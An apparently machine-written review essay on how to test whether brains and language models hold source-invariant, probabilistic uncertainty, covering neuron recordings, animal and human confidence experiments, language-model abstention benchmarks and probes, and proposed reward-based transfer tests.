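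A neuron responds differently each time the same pattern is shown. Some of this variation comes from the randomness of individual spikes, and some from changes in gain, a factor that multiplies the whole response. Hénaff and colleagues proposed that variability in gain signals uncertainty. They estimated this uncertainty by calculating how precisely an ideal decoder could recover the orientation from a neuron's responses. In one neuron, lower contrast nearly tripled the uncertainty, and gain variability rose from 0.10 to 0.25. Averaged over all the neurons, gain variability and uncertainty correlated at 0.80 across the ten combinations of spread and contrast. The median correlation for single neurons was 0.49.

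Neurons whose gain variability rose most at low contrast also tended to show the largest rise with a wide spread, with a correlation of 0.69. This is evidence against separate groups of neurons detecting each cause. The experiment also provides some evidence of feature specificity. Neurons in the visual area V2 respond to texture, unlike those in V1, an earlier stage. Images without a distinctive texture raised gain variability in V2 but not in V1.

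Hénaff and colleagues acknowledge that the invariance was only approximate. In their results, spread accounted for about four times as much of the variation in estimated uncertainty as contrast did, but only about a third as much as contrast did of the variation in gain variability. The signal therefore seems to respond too strongly to contrast.

Low contrast and wide spread may also raise gain variability through the same mechanism, which would make them a weaker test than two sources with little in common. In the proposed model, the brain divides each neuron's response by the summed activity of its neighbours, which is noisy. Low contrast and wide spread both reduce that sum, so its noise has a larger effect and gain varies more. If this model is right, a third source that made orientation harder to judge without reducing the neighbours' activity would not raise gain variability.

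The monkeys were unconscious, so the experiment could not measure behaviour and therefore could not test functionality. Hénaff and colleagues say that testing whether the rest of the brain uses the signal would require an awake animal doing a task.

### Comparing confidence across senses

Behavioural experiments can test for a common scale of confidence without recording brain activity. De Gardelle, Le Corre and Mamassian (2016), in *Confidence as a Common Currency between Vision and Audition*, had people judge whether the second of two striped patches was rotated clockwise and whether the second of two tones was higher. The program kept adjusting the difficulty, so that average accuracy was 80% or 81% in both tasks. After each pair of trials, participants chose the trial they were more confident about. A pair could be two visual trials, two auditory trials or one of each.

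If the brain kept confidence about sights and confidence about sounds in different formats, people should have found it harder to compare the two. To test this, the researchers measured how much more precise people's perceptual judgments were on the trials they chose as more confident, as a percentage of their average precision.

| Task | Compared with the same task | Compared with the other task |
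|---|---|---|
| Visual | 62% | 71% |
| Auditory | 39% | 30% |

The percentages were no lower overall for comparisons between tasks than for comparisons within a task. With both tasks combined, the data from the 20 people in the analysis were 4.3 times as likely if mixing the tasks made no difference than if it made comparisons worse, which is moderate evidence for a common scale. An earlier experiment by the same researchers found the same result for two visual tasks.

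But people might have made these comparisons without a common scale of confidence. They answered faster when they were more confident, to almost the same extent in both tasks, even after the researchers controlled for the difficulty of each stimulus. Someone who picked the trial they had answered faster could have compared sights and sounds equally well. Rahnev lists response speed among the indirect signs of accuracy that the brain might use instead of a probability distribution.

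Other results suggest that the source of uncertainty does matter. Lippl and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Aston and others that found the brain may represent uncertainty from its own noise more accurately than uncertainty from a random environment.

### Confidence in rats

The most complete evidence in animals comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps make predictions. Masset, Ott and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior- And Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, recorded from single neurons there while rats made choices based on either a smell or a sound. The neurons signalled confidence whichever sense the rat had used. Their activity also predicted how long the rat would wait for a reward on that trial and how it would adjust its choices on later trials.

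Waiting time measures confidence because a rat that is probably wrong gains little by staying. Neuroscience News' *Gambling with Confidence* describes earlier work in which rats waited up to 15 seconds, and longer waits predicted correct choices. When the researchers inactivated the orbitofrontal cortex, the rats' choices remained accurate but their waits no longer reflected their confidence. Pohl and colleagues ask for this kind of causal evidence, although the experiment silenced the whole region and not just the confidence signal.

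The second behaviour depends on how surprising a reward is. *Reinforcement biases subsequent perceptual decisions when confidence is low* models surprise as the reward minus the reward the rat expected. If a correct choice earns 1 point and the rat's confidence in its choice is p, it expects p points, so the surprise when it is rewarded is 1 − p. That is 0.05 if the rat was 95% sure and 0.45 if it was 55% sure. The rat should therefore lean more strongly towards the same side next time if it was less sure of the rewarded choice.

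Six rats in that study did randomly mixed smell and sound trials. A rewarded choice about a difficult sound shifted the next choice about a smell, and vice versa. A rule about particular smells could not produce this effect across senses. The shift appeared largest between two smell trials in a row, so the effect may only partly carry over between senses. According to a poster at the FENS Forum (2024), many orbitofrontal neurons kept the same role across two decision tasks, but some changed.

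### Kinds of unanswerable question

A language model can be unsure for seemingly unrelated reasons. It may never have learned a fact, the question may be ambiguous or assume something false, an image may be blurred or a document garbled, or a long calculation may give it many chances to make a mistake. If its uncertainty signal is source-invariant, equal uncertainty from any of these sources should affect its behavior in the same way.

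The largest comparison of how models handle such questions is by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, who tested 20 models on 20 datasets to see whether they would decline to give a definite answer. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) sorts the benchmark's questions by the reason they have no answer:

- the question leaves out a premise that the answer depends on;
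- nobody knows the answer;
- the question contains a false premise;
- the question is a matter of opinion;
- the question can be read in several ways;
- the answer has changed since the model's training.

The benchmark includes answerable questions, so a model cannot do well by declining everything. In the version used for that paper, 44.7% of the 8,220 prompts had no answer. Missing premises, one of the reasons a question may have no answer, account for 13 of the benchmark's partitions, so an average over partitions mostly reflects that one reason.

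Kirichenko and colleagues found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason at length worsened abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training targets. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may abstain at different rates. The title of a 2026 paper, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, also suggests that long reasoning is part of the cause.

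Performance differs greatly between kinds of question. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) reports quality scores from 0 to 1 for models' replies in conversations based on retrieved documents. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.77 on answerable questions, 0.62 on partly answerable ones and 0.32 on underspecified ones. GLM-4.6 scored 0.78, 0.65 and 0.33. Models tended to choose one plausible reading of an underspecified question and answer it, even when the prompt told them to ask for more information.

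These differences do not show that the models lack a source-invariant signal. A model that declines questions with false premises but answers ambiguous ones may be equally unsure of both and treat them differently. Or it may answer the ambiguous ones because it is wrongly confident about them. An experimenter has to measure confidence as well as abstention to distinguish these explanations.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measures how standard confidence scores respond to different sources of uncertainty. The scores indicated less uncertainty on ambiguous questions than on questions that the model got wrong. Token probabilities can be high on an ambiguous question because a vague answer fits several readings. Agreement between repeated answers can be high because the model settles on the same reading every time. But when a question has several correct answers, such as "Name a French city",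 the model's answers vary, so it appears unsure even when each answer is right.

By these measures, the same score means different things depending on the source. The paper illustrates both effects with Gemma 3 12B, the model Kumaran and colleagues used in their advice experiment. If an experimenter matched questions by token probability, the model could therefore be much more likely to get the ambiguous ones wrong than the others. Stated confidence detected ambiguity better in some models.

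Asking a model why it is unsure does not solve this problem. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) found that models tended to call a question ambiguous and seldom said that they lacked the ability to answer it. Benchmark labels have a different weakness. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that these labels describe the question and are the same for every model, whereas gaps in knowledge differ between models.

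### Confidence signals inside models

Researchers can look for a common signal inside a model by training a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activity. They can train the probe on one source of uncertainty and test it on another, as Lippl and colleagues propose for neurons. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports that earlier probes for whether a question has an answer worked across several reading-comprehension benchmarks, but probes for errors and truthfulness carried over only partly to new tasks and subjects. It also notes that several kinds of question may all call for abstention without sharing an internal signal.

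It also tests whether a probe for such a signal can decide when the model should ask for clarification in conversations where the user reveals a task bit by bit. The probe picked out underspecified turns far more precisely than chance, and the model did nearly as well on the tasks as when it was given the true labels. This shows the information is present in a usable form. But the researchers built the link between the signal and the behaviour, so the result does not show that the model uses the signal by itself.

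A probe that works very well on one source may work poorly on others. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) compared probes built on different kinds of internal measurement and found that those that did best on familiar data did not do best on new data. An accurate probe may rely on features peculiar to its training questions rather than on uncertainty itself.

*U-Space* (2026) reduces this risk by comparing nearly identical prompts. One prompt says that a morning van holds 40 crates and an evening van holds 64, and that "it" was loaded to three quarters of capacity. The other replaces "it" with "the morning van". The average difference in the model's activity between such prompts gives a direction for ambiguity. Other pairs gave directions for incomplete information and for general uncertainty. When the researchers translated the ambiguity direction in Qwen3.5 into words, the closest matches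 included both "ambiguous" and "uncertainty".

This looks like the intermediate case that Lippl and colleagues describe, in which a signal contains information about both the uncertainty and its source. It does not show whether the model acts on the part shared across sources. Each direction also comes from only 12 pairs of prompts, so it may partly reflect their wording.

A signal can also exist without affecting behaviour. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models register internally whether a problem has a solution but often fail to abstain when it doesn't. In Walker and colleagues' terms, the signal is sensitive but has little functionality.

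### A matched-confidence experiment

None of these studies matches a model's confidence across different sources of uncertainty and then compares its behavior. An experiment could do this with questions about obscure facts, ambiguous questions and long calculations. The questions must have correct answers, because a model's accuracy on unanswerable questions is zero and cannot match its accuracy on other questions.

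An ambiguous question can have a correct answer if the experimenter knows what the person asking it meant. Suppose 70% of people who ask about flights to Portland mean the city in Oregon. A model that always assumes Oregon, and knows the flights, will be right 70% of the time. A model will also be right about 70% of the time on a 20-step calculation if it gets each step right 98.2% of the time and never catches a mistake (0.982^20 ≈ 0.70).

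For each source of uncertainty, the experimenter would ask for the model's confidence in one conversation, keep the questions on which it states 70%, and check that about 70% of those answers are correct. In a new conversation that does not mention confidence, the model could then answer each question for 1 point if correct or decline it for a guaranteed 0.7 points. At 70% confidence the two options are worth the same on average, so even a slight difference in how the model treats the sources should change how often it declines.

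| Accuracy across sources | Rate of declining | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | The model treats equal uncertainty alike |
| Equal | Unequal | The model responds to the source as well |
| Unequal | Equal | The model follows its stated figure, which is less accurate for some sources |
| Unequal | Unequal | Unclear |

The last row shows why the check on accuracy matters. Suppose the model is right on 70% of the obscure facts but only 50% of the ambiguous questions, and declines 40% of the first set and 60% of the second. These rates of declining fit two explanations. The model may have learned to decline ambiguously worded questions more often, whatever its chance of being right. Or it may have a source-invariant signal that is more accurate than its stated confidence, and decline the ambiguous questions more often because that signal indicates a lower chance of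 being right.

Confirming that accuracy is equal takes many questions. With 400 in each set, the margin of error on the difference between two sets is about 6 percentage points. Reducing it to 3 points takes about 1,800 questions per set.

Two sets of questions can have the same average confidence but differ in how much it varies from question to question. Suppose the model's internal confidence is 0.7 for every obscure fact, while for the calculations it is 0.9 on 70% of the questions and about 0.23 on the rest, which also averages 0.7. If the sure reward is 0.6 points, a model that follows its internal confidence perfectly will answer all the obscure facts and decline 30% of the calculations. It would appear to treat the sources differently, although it applies the same rule to both. The experimenter should therefore check whether token probabilities, or a probe, separate right answers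 from wrong ones equally well within each set.

A model that never declines would pass the test for the wrong reason, since its rate of declining would be zero for every source. This is a real risk because the models that Wang and colleagues tested answered almost everything, even under heavy penalties. The experiment also needs questions at other confidence levels, such as 50% and 90%, to show that the model declines more often when it is less sure.

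### Surface cues that imitate invariance

Equal rates of declining could also come from a surface cue that all three sources share. Obscure facts, ambiguous questions and long calculations might all make a model write more before it answers. A model that had learned to decline after writing a lot would then treat the three alike without representing its uncertainty. Reasoning length would play the same part as response time in the experiment by de Gardelle and colleagues. *From Signals to Transfer* cites work by Santilli and others in which response length biased both the confidence scores and the judgments of which answers were correct, distorting AUROC.

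Pairs of nearly identical questions, like those in *U-Space*, provide a control. The experimenter could name the city in the ambiguous question, supply the obscure fact or give an intermediate result in the calculation. Each change makes the model more accurate but barely alters the text. If the model acts on its uncertainty, it should decline less often after each change, and changes that raise accuracy equally should reduce how often it declines by the same amount. Adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length should make no difference.

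These changes can also confirm that each question is in the right set. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), clarifying the question reduced uncertainty most when ambiguity was the cause and least when the model lacked knowledge. If an "ambiguous" question is just as hard for the model after clarification, it is probably in the wrong set.

Another surface cue is that the question looks odd. A benchmark used in *Dr. No* (2026), which tests abstention in models that read images, includes some items where the question does not fit the image and others where it fits but the correct answer is missing from the options. A model that only detects odd questions would decline the first kind and answer the second.

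Another example from *U-Space* can be used to test feature specificity separately. A shipment's charge consists of freight at 320 pounds, duty at 145 pounds and a handling fee that nobody recorded, and five recipients split the total equally. The model can know that each recipient's share of the freight and duty is 93 pounds, but not what each recipient pays in total. If its uncertainty concerns the handling fee, it should decline to give the total payment but give the share of freight and duty as readily as when the fee is known. A model that declines to give either amount is probably responding to a general impression that something is missing.

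## Carrying uncertainty into a new task

An animal could still use a signal that responds equally to darkness and rain in a crude rule. For example, it might let one extra car pass whenever the signal is high, without estimating its chance of being hit. Watching it cross the same road more often won't show whether it estimates that chance, because almost any behaviour in one task fits some probabilistic model, a problem called model indeterminacy. Lippl and colleagues therefore test whether the animal also uses its uncertainty correctly in a second task.

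### Predicting one task from another

The researcher uses the subject's behaviour in one task to fit a model of what the subject assumes about the world and how uncertain it is in each condition, such as bright or dim light. The researcher then holds the model fixed and teaches the subject a new task in bright light only. When the light is later dimmed, the subject has to do the new task at a level of uncertainty it has experienced only in the old one. The researcher can predict what it will do from the fixed model and probability theory.

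A subject that learns a separate rule for each task has had no chance to learn what to do in dim light. It may keep using its bright-light rule or guess, but we have no reason to expect it to behave as predicted. The test also doesn't require the subject to behave optimally. If a pedestrian wrongly believes that all cars are slow, the fitted model includes that belief and predicts the resulting mistakes.

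A system that can carry its uncertainty into a new task also has less to learn. Koblinger and colleagues give the example of someone looking for a parked bicycle when a car now blocks the way to the right. If the person has probabilities for where the bicycle might be, they only have to lower the value of turning right. A system that maps what it sees directly onto a turn has to learn a new mapping.

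### Expected values

Lippl and colleagues accept two kinds of computation as tests. One, which they call marginalisation, is finding the expected value of a function of an uncertain quantity. For example, if a subject learns to predict x² and is penalised by squared error, its best answer is the average of x² over all the values x might have.

If x is equally likely to be 2 or 4, its mean is 3 and its standard deviation (SD) is 1. The squares are 4 and 16, so the mean of x² is 10. If x is equally likely to be 1 or 5, its mean is still 3, but its SD is 2 and the mean of x² is 13. For any distribution with mean μ and SD σ, the mean of x² is μ² + σ².

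| Method, when the mean is 3 | SD 0 | SD 1 | SD 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average x² over the possible values | 9 | 10 | 13 |
| Square the best guess | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Square the best guess and add 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A subject trained only at an SD of 1 could have learned the last method, which gives the right answer for every mean at that SD. Testing the subject on new values of x would not reveal the error, so the test has to change the SD. The function also has to be curved, because the expected value of a linear function doesn't depend on the SD. For 2x + 1, it is 7 in every column, the same as for a best guess with no uncertainty.

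The calculation does not require an explicit sum. Some theories hold that fluctuating brain activity represents a series of samples from a distribution. Averaging the squares of the samples gives the expected value of x², and the same method works for any other function. In another proposal, called distributed distributional codes, neurons carry the expected values of a fixed set of functions. If the set contains x and x², the brain can find the expected value of x² − 2x by subtracting twice the expected value of x from the expected value of x². With a mean of 3 and an SD of 1, that gives 10 − 6 = 4.

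According to Lippl and colleagues, these codes make transfer easy, but nobody has yet shown, through behaviour or effects on other neurons, that a sampling code in the brain supports transfer. Networks based on a third scheme, probabilistic population codes, can learn to approximate expected values for several functions. But they could learn other answers just as well, so the scheme does not explain why a network would answer correctly on a task it wasn't trained on.

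A system's design cannot settle the question either. A variational autoencoder, a type of neural network, explicitly describes each input by a probability distribution over hidden variables. But the network can perform similarly when the distribution is replaced with non-probabilistic methods of keeping its solutions simple, so the distribution may not be representing uncertainty.

### A change of variables

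The other computation turns a distribution over one quantity into a distribution over another that depends on it. Lippl and colleagues suggest teaching people to use a car's speed to predict how long it will take to travel between two junctions. People would learn this while they can see the car clearly, then do it in poor visibility, where they would have to convert a range of possible speeds into a range of possible times.

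An exponential function shows why the conversion makes an unusual prediction. Let y = exp(x), where x is Gaussian with a mean of 1, and ask for the most probable value of y. The obvious answer is exp(1), or about 2.72, but this is right only when x is certain. The exponential stretches the scale more at higher values, which spreads the probability there more thinly. The density of y is the density of x at ln y, divided by y. Its logarithm, leaving out a constant, is

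−(ln y − μ)² / (2σ²) − ln y

If ln y is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the most probable value of y is exp(μ − σ²), which is below the median, exp(μ). The expected value of y is exp(μ + σ²/2), which is above the median.

| SD of x, when the mean is 1 | Most probable y | Expected y | Exponential of the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| 0.5 | 2.12 | 3.08 | 2.72 |
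| 1 | 1.00 | 4.48 | 2.72 |

An experimenter can change which answer is best by changing the scoring rule. Rewarding only near-exact answers favours the most probable value, while penalising squared error favours the expected value. A subject that habitually guesses low when unsure might do well under one rule but would do badly under the other.

### Why priors and cues do not qualify

Relying more on a prior when the evidence is poor looks like a good sign of probabilistic reasoning, but a simple rule gives the same result. Suppose cars on a road usually travel at 20 mph, and a represents how unsure the observer is of a measurement. The observer estimates the speed as

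a/(1 + a) × 20 + 1/(1 + a) × measurement

If the measurement is 40 mph, the estimate is 30 mph when a is 1 and 25 mph when a is 3. Someone could adopt this rule simply because it seems sensible to trust a poor measurement less. Bayes' rule gives the same estimates for a Gaussian prior with a variance of 1 and Gaussian errors with a variance of a.

Testing a second task doesn't help here because, as with sight and touch, adding penalties gives the same prediction as multiplying probabilities. Lippl and colleagues argue that neither combining cues nor applying a prior can show that the computation is probabilistic, though they don't deny that it can be. There may be further computations that can show this, beyond the two they describe.

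### From opting out to unequal rewards

Their main proposed experiment uses a striped pattern and an arrow. People judge whether the arrow points clockwise or anticlockwise of the stripes, and can opt out for a smaller, certain reward. Low contrast and added noise make some patterns harder to judge. People then learn a task with no opt-out, in which one answer earns a larger reward than the other if it is correct. They practise this task on a limited range of patterns before seeing the full range.

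For example, suppose the arrow's apparent angle from the stripes has an SD of 2° for clear patterns and 6° for noisy ones. In the opt-out task, a correct answer earns 1 point and opting out earns 0.8. A person with no prior expectation about the angle is 80% sure of its direction when it looks 0.84 SDs from zero, so they should opt out when it looks closer to zero than that. In the new task, a correct "clockwise" earns 3 points and a correct "anticlockwise" earns 1. The person should then answer "clockwise" whenever its probability exceeds 25%, which is the case unless the arrow looks more than 0.67 SDs anticlockwise.

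| Pattern | Opts out if the angle looks smaller than | Answers "clockwise" unless the arrow looks anticlockwise by more than |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1.7° | 1.3° |
| Noisy | 5.0° | 4.0° |

The experimenter estimates both SDs from the opt-out task and teaches the unequal rewards using only clear patterns. When the patterns become noisy, someone who has learned a fixed boundary of 1.3° will keep it, while someone who works out expected rewards will move the boundary to 4.0° without practice.

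Unequal rewards matter because they give people a reason to move the boundary, which *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making* (2023) makes a general requirement for such experiments. With equal rewards and symmetrical categories, the best boundary is zero for both clear and noisy patterns, so a person who ignored uncertainty would still pass the test.

This example still allows a shortcut, because both boundaries are proportional to the SD. A person with only a rough sense of doubt could learn to set the second boundary at four-fifths of the first. Changing the rewards again would help rule this out. If a correct "clockwise" earned 9 points instead of 3, the boundaries should move to 2.6° and 7.7°, and the four-fifths rule gives neither. Lippl and colleagues similarly argue that each additional function a subject handles correctly makes a non-probabilistic explanation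 less plausible.

### Bayesian transfer in people

The idea of testing transfer predates this proposal. In *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, Maloney and Mamassian (2009) argued that near-optimal performance is necessary but weak evidence for that theory. They showed that a process with little resemblance to Bayesian calculation can combine cues almost optimally. They proposed testing whether people can do new tasks in familiar settings, or familiar tasks in new settings, without further learning, and interpreted some existing movement experiments as tests of this kind.

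Bayesian transfer divides a task into three parts: a prior, a likelihood (how probable each observation is for each state of the world) and a set of rewards. The experimenter replaces one part and checks whether people keep using the others. Lippl and colleagues think this work has produced the best evidence so far for probabilistic representations. But they object that it often assumes people have an optimal model of the task, and that some of its results can be explained without probabilistic representations.

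In one such case, a 2014 study by Sato and Kording, people had to combine a prior and a likelihood that they had learned but never seen together. Both were Gaussian, and the penalty was the squared error. The best answer was therefore the mean of the combined distribution, which for a Gaussian is also its peak, so people could have found it by minimising a sum of penalties, as in cue combination. A reward that depended on a curved function of the answer, or that penalised errors more in one direction, would have distinguished between the two explanations.

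Whiteley and Sahani (2008), in *Implicit knowledge of visual uncertainty guides decisions with asymmetric outcomes*, avoided this problem. People judged which of two visual stimuli was shifted further to one side, and the two answers carried different rewards. The right choice depended on both their best guess about the positions and how likely that guess was to be wrong. People came close to the optimal strategy without immediate feedback from which to learn it.

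That is good evidence that people can combine new rewards with uncertainty they already represent. It falls short of the full test, which would fit a model in one task and use it to predict behavior in another at untrained levels of uncertainty. The ability also seems to depend on how complex the stimuli are. In Whiteley's 2008 thesis, *Uncertainty, reward, and attention in the Bayesian brain*, which includes this line of work, people combined rewards and uncertainty correctly for very simple stimuli but not for highly complex ones. Brain imaging in the thesis suggested that rewards affect the regions that select actions rather than those that process what people see. This fits the idea of a separate estimate that different tasks can use.

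People in other experiments responded too weakly to incentives. In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* (2026), about 200 people in each of five conditions adjusted their decision boundaries in response to factors such as expected outcomes and rewards. They moved the boundaries in the right direction every time, but not far enough to earn the most.

Monkeys can make the opposite mistake. *Can Monkeys Choose Optimally When Faced with Noisy Stimuli and Unequal Rewards?* (2009) estimated two monkeys' sensitivity from trials with equal rewards, then calculated how far unequal rewards should shift their choices. Both monkeys shifted too far. This resembles a transfer test, but the results are averaged over all sessions, and the monkeys had time during those sessions to learn the unequal rewards directly.

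An observer may have probabilities and still make shifts of the wrong size. For example, a person may dislike risk, or a monkey may value a large reward more than its volume of juice would suggest. If so, the same preference should explain the shifts at every level of uncertainty.

Inconsistent choices are harder to excuse. In *Gambling in the Visual Periphery*, Zhang, Morvan and Maloney (2010) first measured how well eight people could identify targets at different contrasts and distances from the centre of gaze. The participants then chose which of two targets they would rather attempt, such as a faint one 2° from the centre or a clear one 10° away. All eight systematically misjudged their own abilities. Seven also failed a test of transitivity, which requires a person who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. These errors, together with occasional failures to prefer a plainly easier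 target, cost participants 10% to 18% of their winnings.

A false belief about one's eyesight could explain the misjudgments but not the intransitive choices, because anyone who gives each target a single probability of success and picks the higher one will choose transitively. The results are also relevant to source invariance. Contrast and distance both cause the same uncertainty, but people do not seem to have converted them reliably to a common scale.

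Confidence reports can also leave out information that an ideal observer would use. Gunniya Prakash, Moon and Goris (2026), in *Perceptual confidence seems blind to prior information*, asked people whether a noisy pattern was tilted clockwise or anticlockwise of 45°, and whether their confidence was high or low. In some blocks of 120 trials, the pattern's orientation came from an even spread, while in others it was always one of two. People knew which kind of block they were in.

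Knowing which tilts are possible in a block should change people's confidence but not their choice. Suppose the pattern looks 3° clockwise of 45° and perceptual noise has an SD of 6°. If the possible tilts are spread widely and evenly, the chance that the pattern is clockwise is about 69%. If the only possible tilts are 10° either way, the chance is about 84%. People's choices closely matched the Bayesian prediction, but they ignored the difference between the blocks when judging their confidence.

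The mismatch shows that fitting choices in one task can produce the wrong model for predicting confidence in another, so the relevant assumptions have to affect behaviour in the first task. It doesn't prove that choices and confidence come from different distributions. Someone who ignored the block would make the same choices, so one distribution without the prior could explain both choices and confidence.

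### Beliefs about faces in two tasks

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2013), in *Cognitive Tomography Reveals Complex, Task-Independent Mental Representations*, predicted individual people's choices in one task from their choices in another. They used three-dimensional scans to build a two-dimensional map on which similarly shaped faces are close together. Ten people each did both tasks, choosing the more familiar of two faces in one and the odd one out of three in the other.

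The researchers assumed that each person has a probability distribution over the map that reflects which faces they expect to meet. In the familiarity task, their model picks the face with the higher probability. In the odd-one-out task, it compares three hypotheses about which picture shows a different face, with the other two being noisy views of the same face. In 90% of the odd-one-out trials, the three faces were equally far apart on the map, so the model could distinguish between the hypotheses only by using the person's distribution. The model is more likely to treat two slightly different pictures as different faces in regions where the person expects many faces.

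The researchers estimated each person's distribution from their choices, separately for each task. The distributions varied greatly between people but were similar across tasks for the same person. Those estimated from familiarity judgments predicted odd-one-out choices as accurately as those estimated from the odd-one-out task itself. The match was closest for people who answered most consistently when they saw the same faces again, which suggests that much of the remaining difference between tasks was noise.

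The study also ruled out some simpler explanations. Rules that always picked the most familiar face as the odd one out, or always the least familiar, predicted the choices less well. A standard machine-learning classifier trained directly on the choices in one task did no better within that task and could make no predictions for the other. Replacing each distribution with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance made predictions worse in both tasks. This bears on Rahnev's doubt that the brain uses more than a best guess and a measure of spread, although these distributions describe long-term expectations rather than uncertainty about a single stimulus.

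For the same reason, the study only partly tests task transfer as Lippl and colleagues define it. It shows that people carry beliefs about faces from one task to another. But the experimenters did not make the faces harder to see, so the study could not test whether people adjust correctly to a level of uncertainty that is new to the task.

### Transfer in monkeys

In animals, researchers have mostly tested whether a response that expresses confidence carries over to a new task. In *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys* (2007), Kornell, Son and Terrace trained two rhesus monkeys to bet on their answers to perceptual questions. A risky bet won or lost tokens depending on whether the answer was correct, while a safe bet always earned a small gain. When the monkeys moved to a memory task, they immediately placed more risky bets after correct answers than after wrong ones.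 In a separate experiment, they could ask for hints while learning sequences of pictures, and they asked for fewer as they learned.

The bets are evidence that the monkeys had not simply learned to react to particular pictures, because the memory task used different stimuli and a different kind of judgment. But the monkeys bet after answering, so they could have relied on how quickly or hesitantly they had just responded, a cue that would carry over to almost any task.

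In *An assessment of domain-general metacognitive responding in rhesus monkeys*, Brown, Templer and Hampton (2017) let monkeys decline perceptual tests for a small guaranteed reward, then introduced new perceptual tests and a memory test. Transfer to the new perceptual tests was weak at first and became reliable in a later experiment. Transfer to the memory test was mixed and varied between monkeys. In one version, the monkeys had to decide whether to take the memory test before it appeared, so they could not have been reacting to how hard it looked.

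In rats, the orbitofrontal neurons that signal confidence about both smells and sounds suggest how such transfer might work. The monkey experiments establish less than the test with unequal rewards would. A monkey that bets more after correct answers in a new task has some signal of being right, but a rough two-level signal could produce that pattern. To show that the signal acts as a probability, researchers would have to predict how often the monkey should take a risky bet when the stakes change.

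### Uncertainty about several things at once

Even a successful transfer test may not show how much uncertainty the brain represents. Someone looking for a bicycle might represent uncertainty only about its location, which the current decision depends on, or also about its colour in the dark, the layout of the racks and the path of an approaching car. Koblinger and colleagues call the first kind of representation task-dependent and the second fully Bayesian. In their 2021 review, they found support for probabilistic representations of whatever a decision depends on, but not enough behavioural evidence for fully Bayesian ones.

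An experiment must meet two conditions to tell these apart. The stimulus needs several features that differ in how uncertain they are, or people could use a single uncertainty value for the whole scene. People must also not know which feature matters until the stimulus is gone, or they could represent uncertainty about that feature alone. The review found only two suitable studies. In both, people saw several items that differed in contrast or in how much attention a cue drew to them, and learned only afterwards which item to report. People in both studies knew how uncertain they were about each item.

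Even these results concern each item separately. A full joint distribution also includes how the uncertainties are related. Suppose a pedestrian misjudges a car's size and so overestimates both its distance and its speed by 10%. The estimated arrival time is distance divided by speed, so the errors cancel. A pedestrian who knows only the separate error ranges will think the arrival time is less certain than it is. Koblinger and colleagues suggest using rewards that depend on two features together to test for joint distributions.

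A later thesis by the review's first author, *In search of uncertainty* (Koblinger, 2024), supports part of the fully Bayesian view. In its experiments, people represented uncertainty about several features at the same time. Their reports of uncertainty about orientation seemed to come from a perceptual estimate that built up gradually, rather than from a substitute such as contrast. The thesis treats this as a prerequisite for fully Bayesian representations, so whether people represent joint distributions remains open. It also reports preliminary evidence from mice that activity in the primary visual cortex represents uncertainty about what the animal sees rather than about the decision it has to make.

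## Whether models answer or abstain as their stated confidence implies

Experimenters can test a language model by changing the rewards, much as they test a person or a monkey, and they only have to change a number in the prompt. If a model treats its stated confidence as a probability, it should decline more questions as the penalty for a wrong answer grows.

### The confidence that a penalty requires

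Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and declining earns nothing. At confidence c, answering earns on average

c × 1 − (1 − c) × L = c(1 + L) − L

which is zero or more when

c ≥ L/(1 + L)

With a penalty of 9, the threshold is 9/10, or 90%. A model that states 80% confidence should decline, because answering would earn 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average. Penalties of 1, 3 and 99 give thresholds of 50%, 75% and 99%.

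This rule is equivalent to the expected-reward rule for a sure reward. A sure reward of t points for declining, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, gives the same threshold as a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, so a sure reward of 0.9 is equivalent to a penalty of 9. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a third version, in which the prompt specifies the threshold. At a threshold of 85%, a correct answer earns 0.15, a wrong one loses 0.85 and declining earns 0.

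Declining may also have a downside, since the user still needs an answer. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) deducts C points for refusing an answerable question, which lowers the threshold to (L − C)/(1 + L). If L is 9 and C is 2, the threshold is 70%. The model that states 80% should now answer, because answering loses 1 point on average, which is less than the 2 points lost by declining.

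### Ten models under rising penalties

Wang and colleagues ran this test, which they call RiskEval, on ten models from 2025 with penalties from 0.1 to 100. They used 128 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 128 school-level maths problems from GSM8K and all of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In the prompt, they gave the scoring rule but not the threshold, and asked for the model's "best answer" and a numerical confidence in the same reply. The model could write "ABSTAIN" instead.

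They scored the decisions in two ways. Policy consistency is the share of decisions that follow the threshold rule, given the model's own stated confidence. Normalised regret is the distance between the stated confidence and the threshold if the decision breaks the rule, and zero otherwise. A model that states 80% confidence and answers despite a 90% threshold has a regret of 0.1. This equals its expected loss, here 1 point, divided by 1 + L, here 10.

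Abstention barely changed with the penalty. The table shows averages on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more, where the threshold is at least 91%. The scores are average points divided by 1 + L. The last column shows what each model would have scored if the researchers had applied the threshold rule to its stated confidence.

| Model | Stated confidence | Policy consistency | Regret | Score, own decisions | Score, threshold rule |
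|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | 0.117 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | 0.159 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
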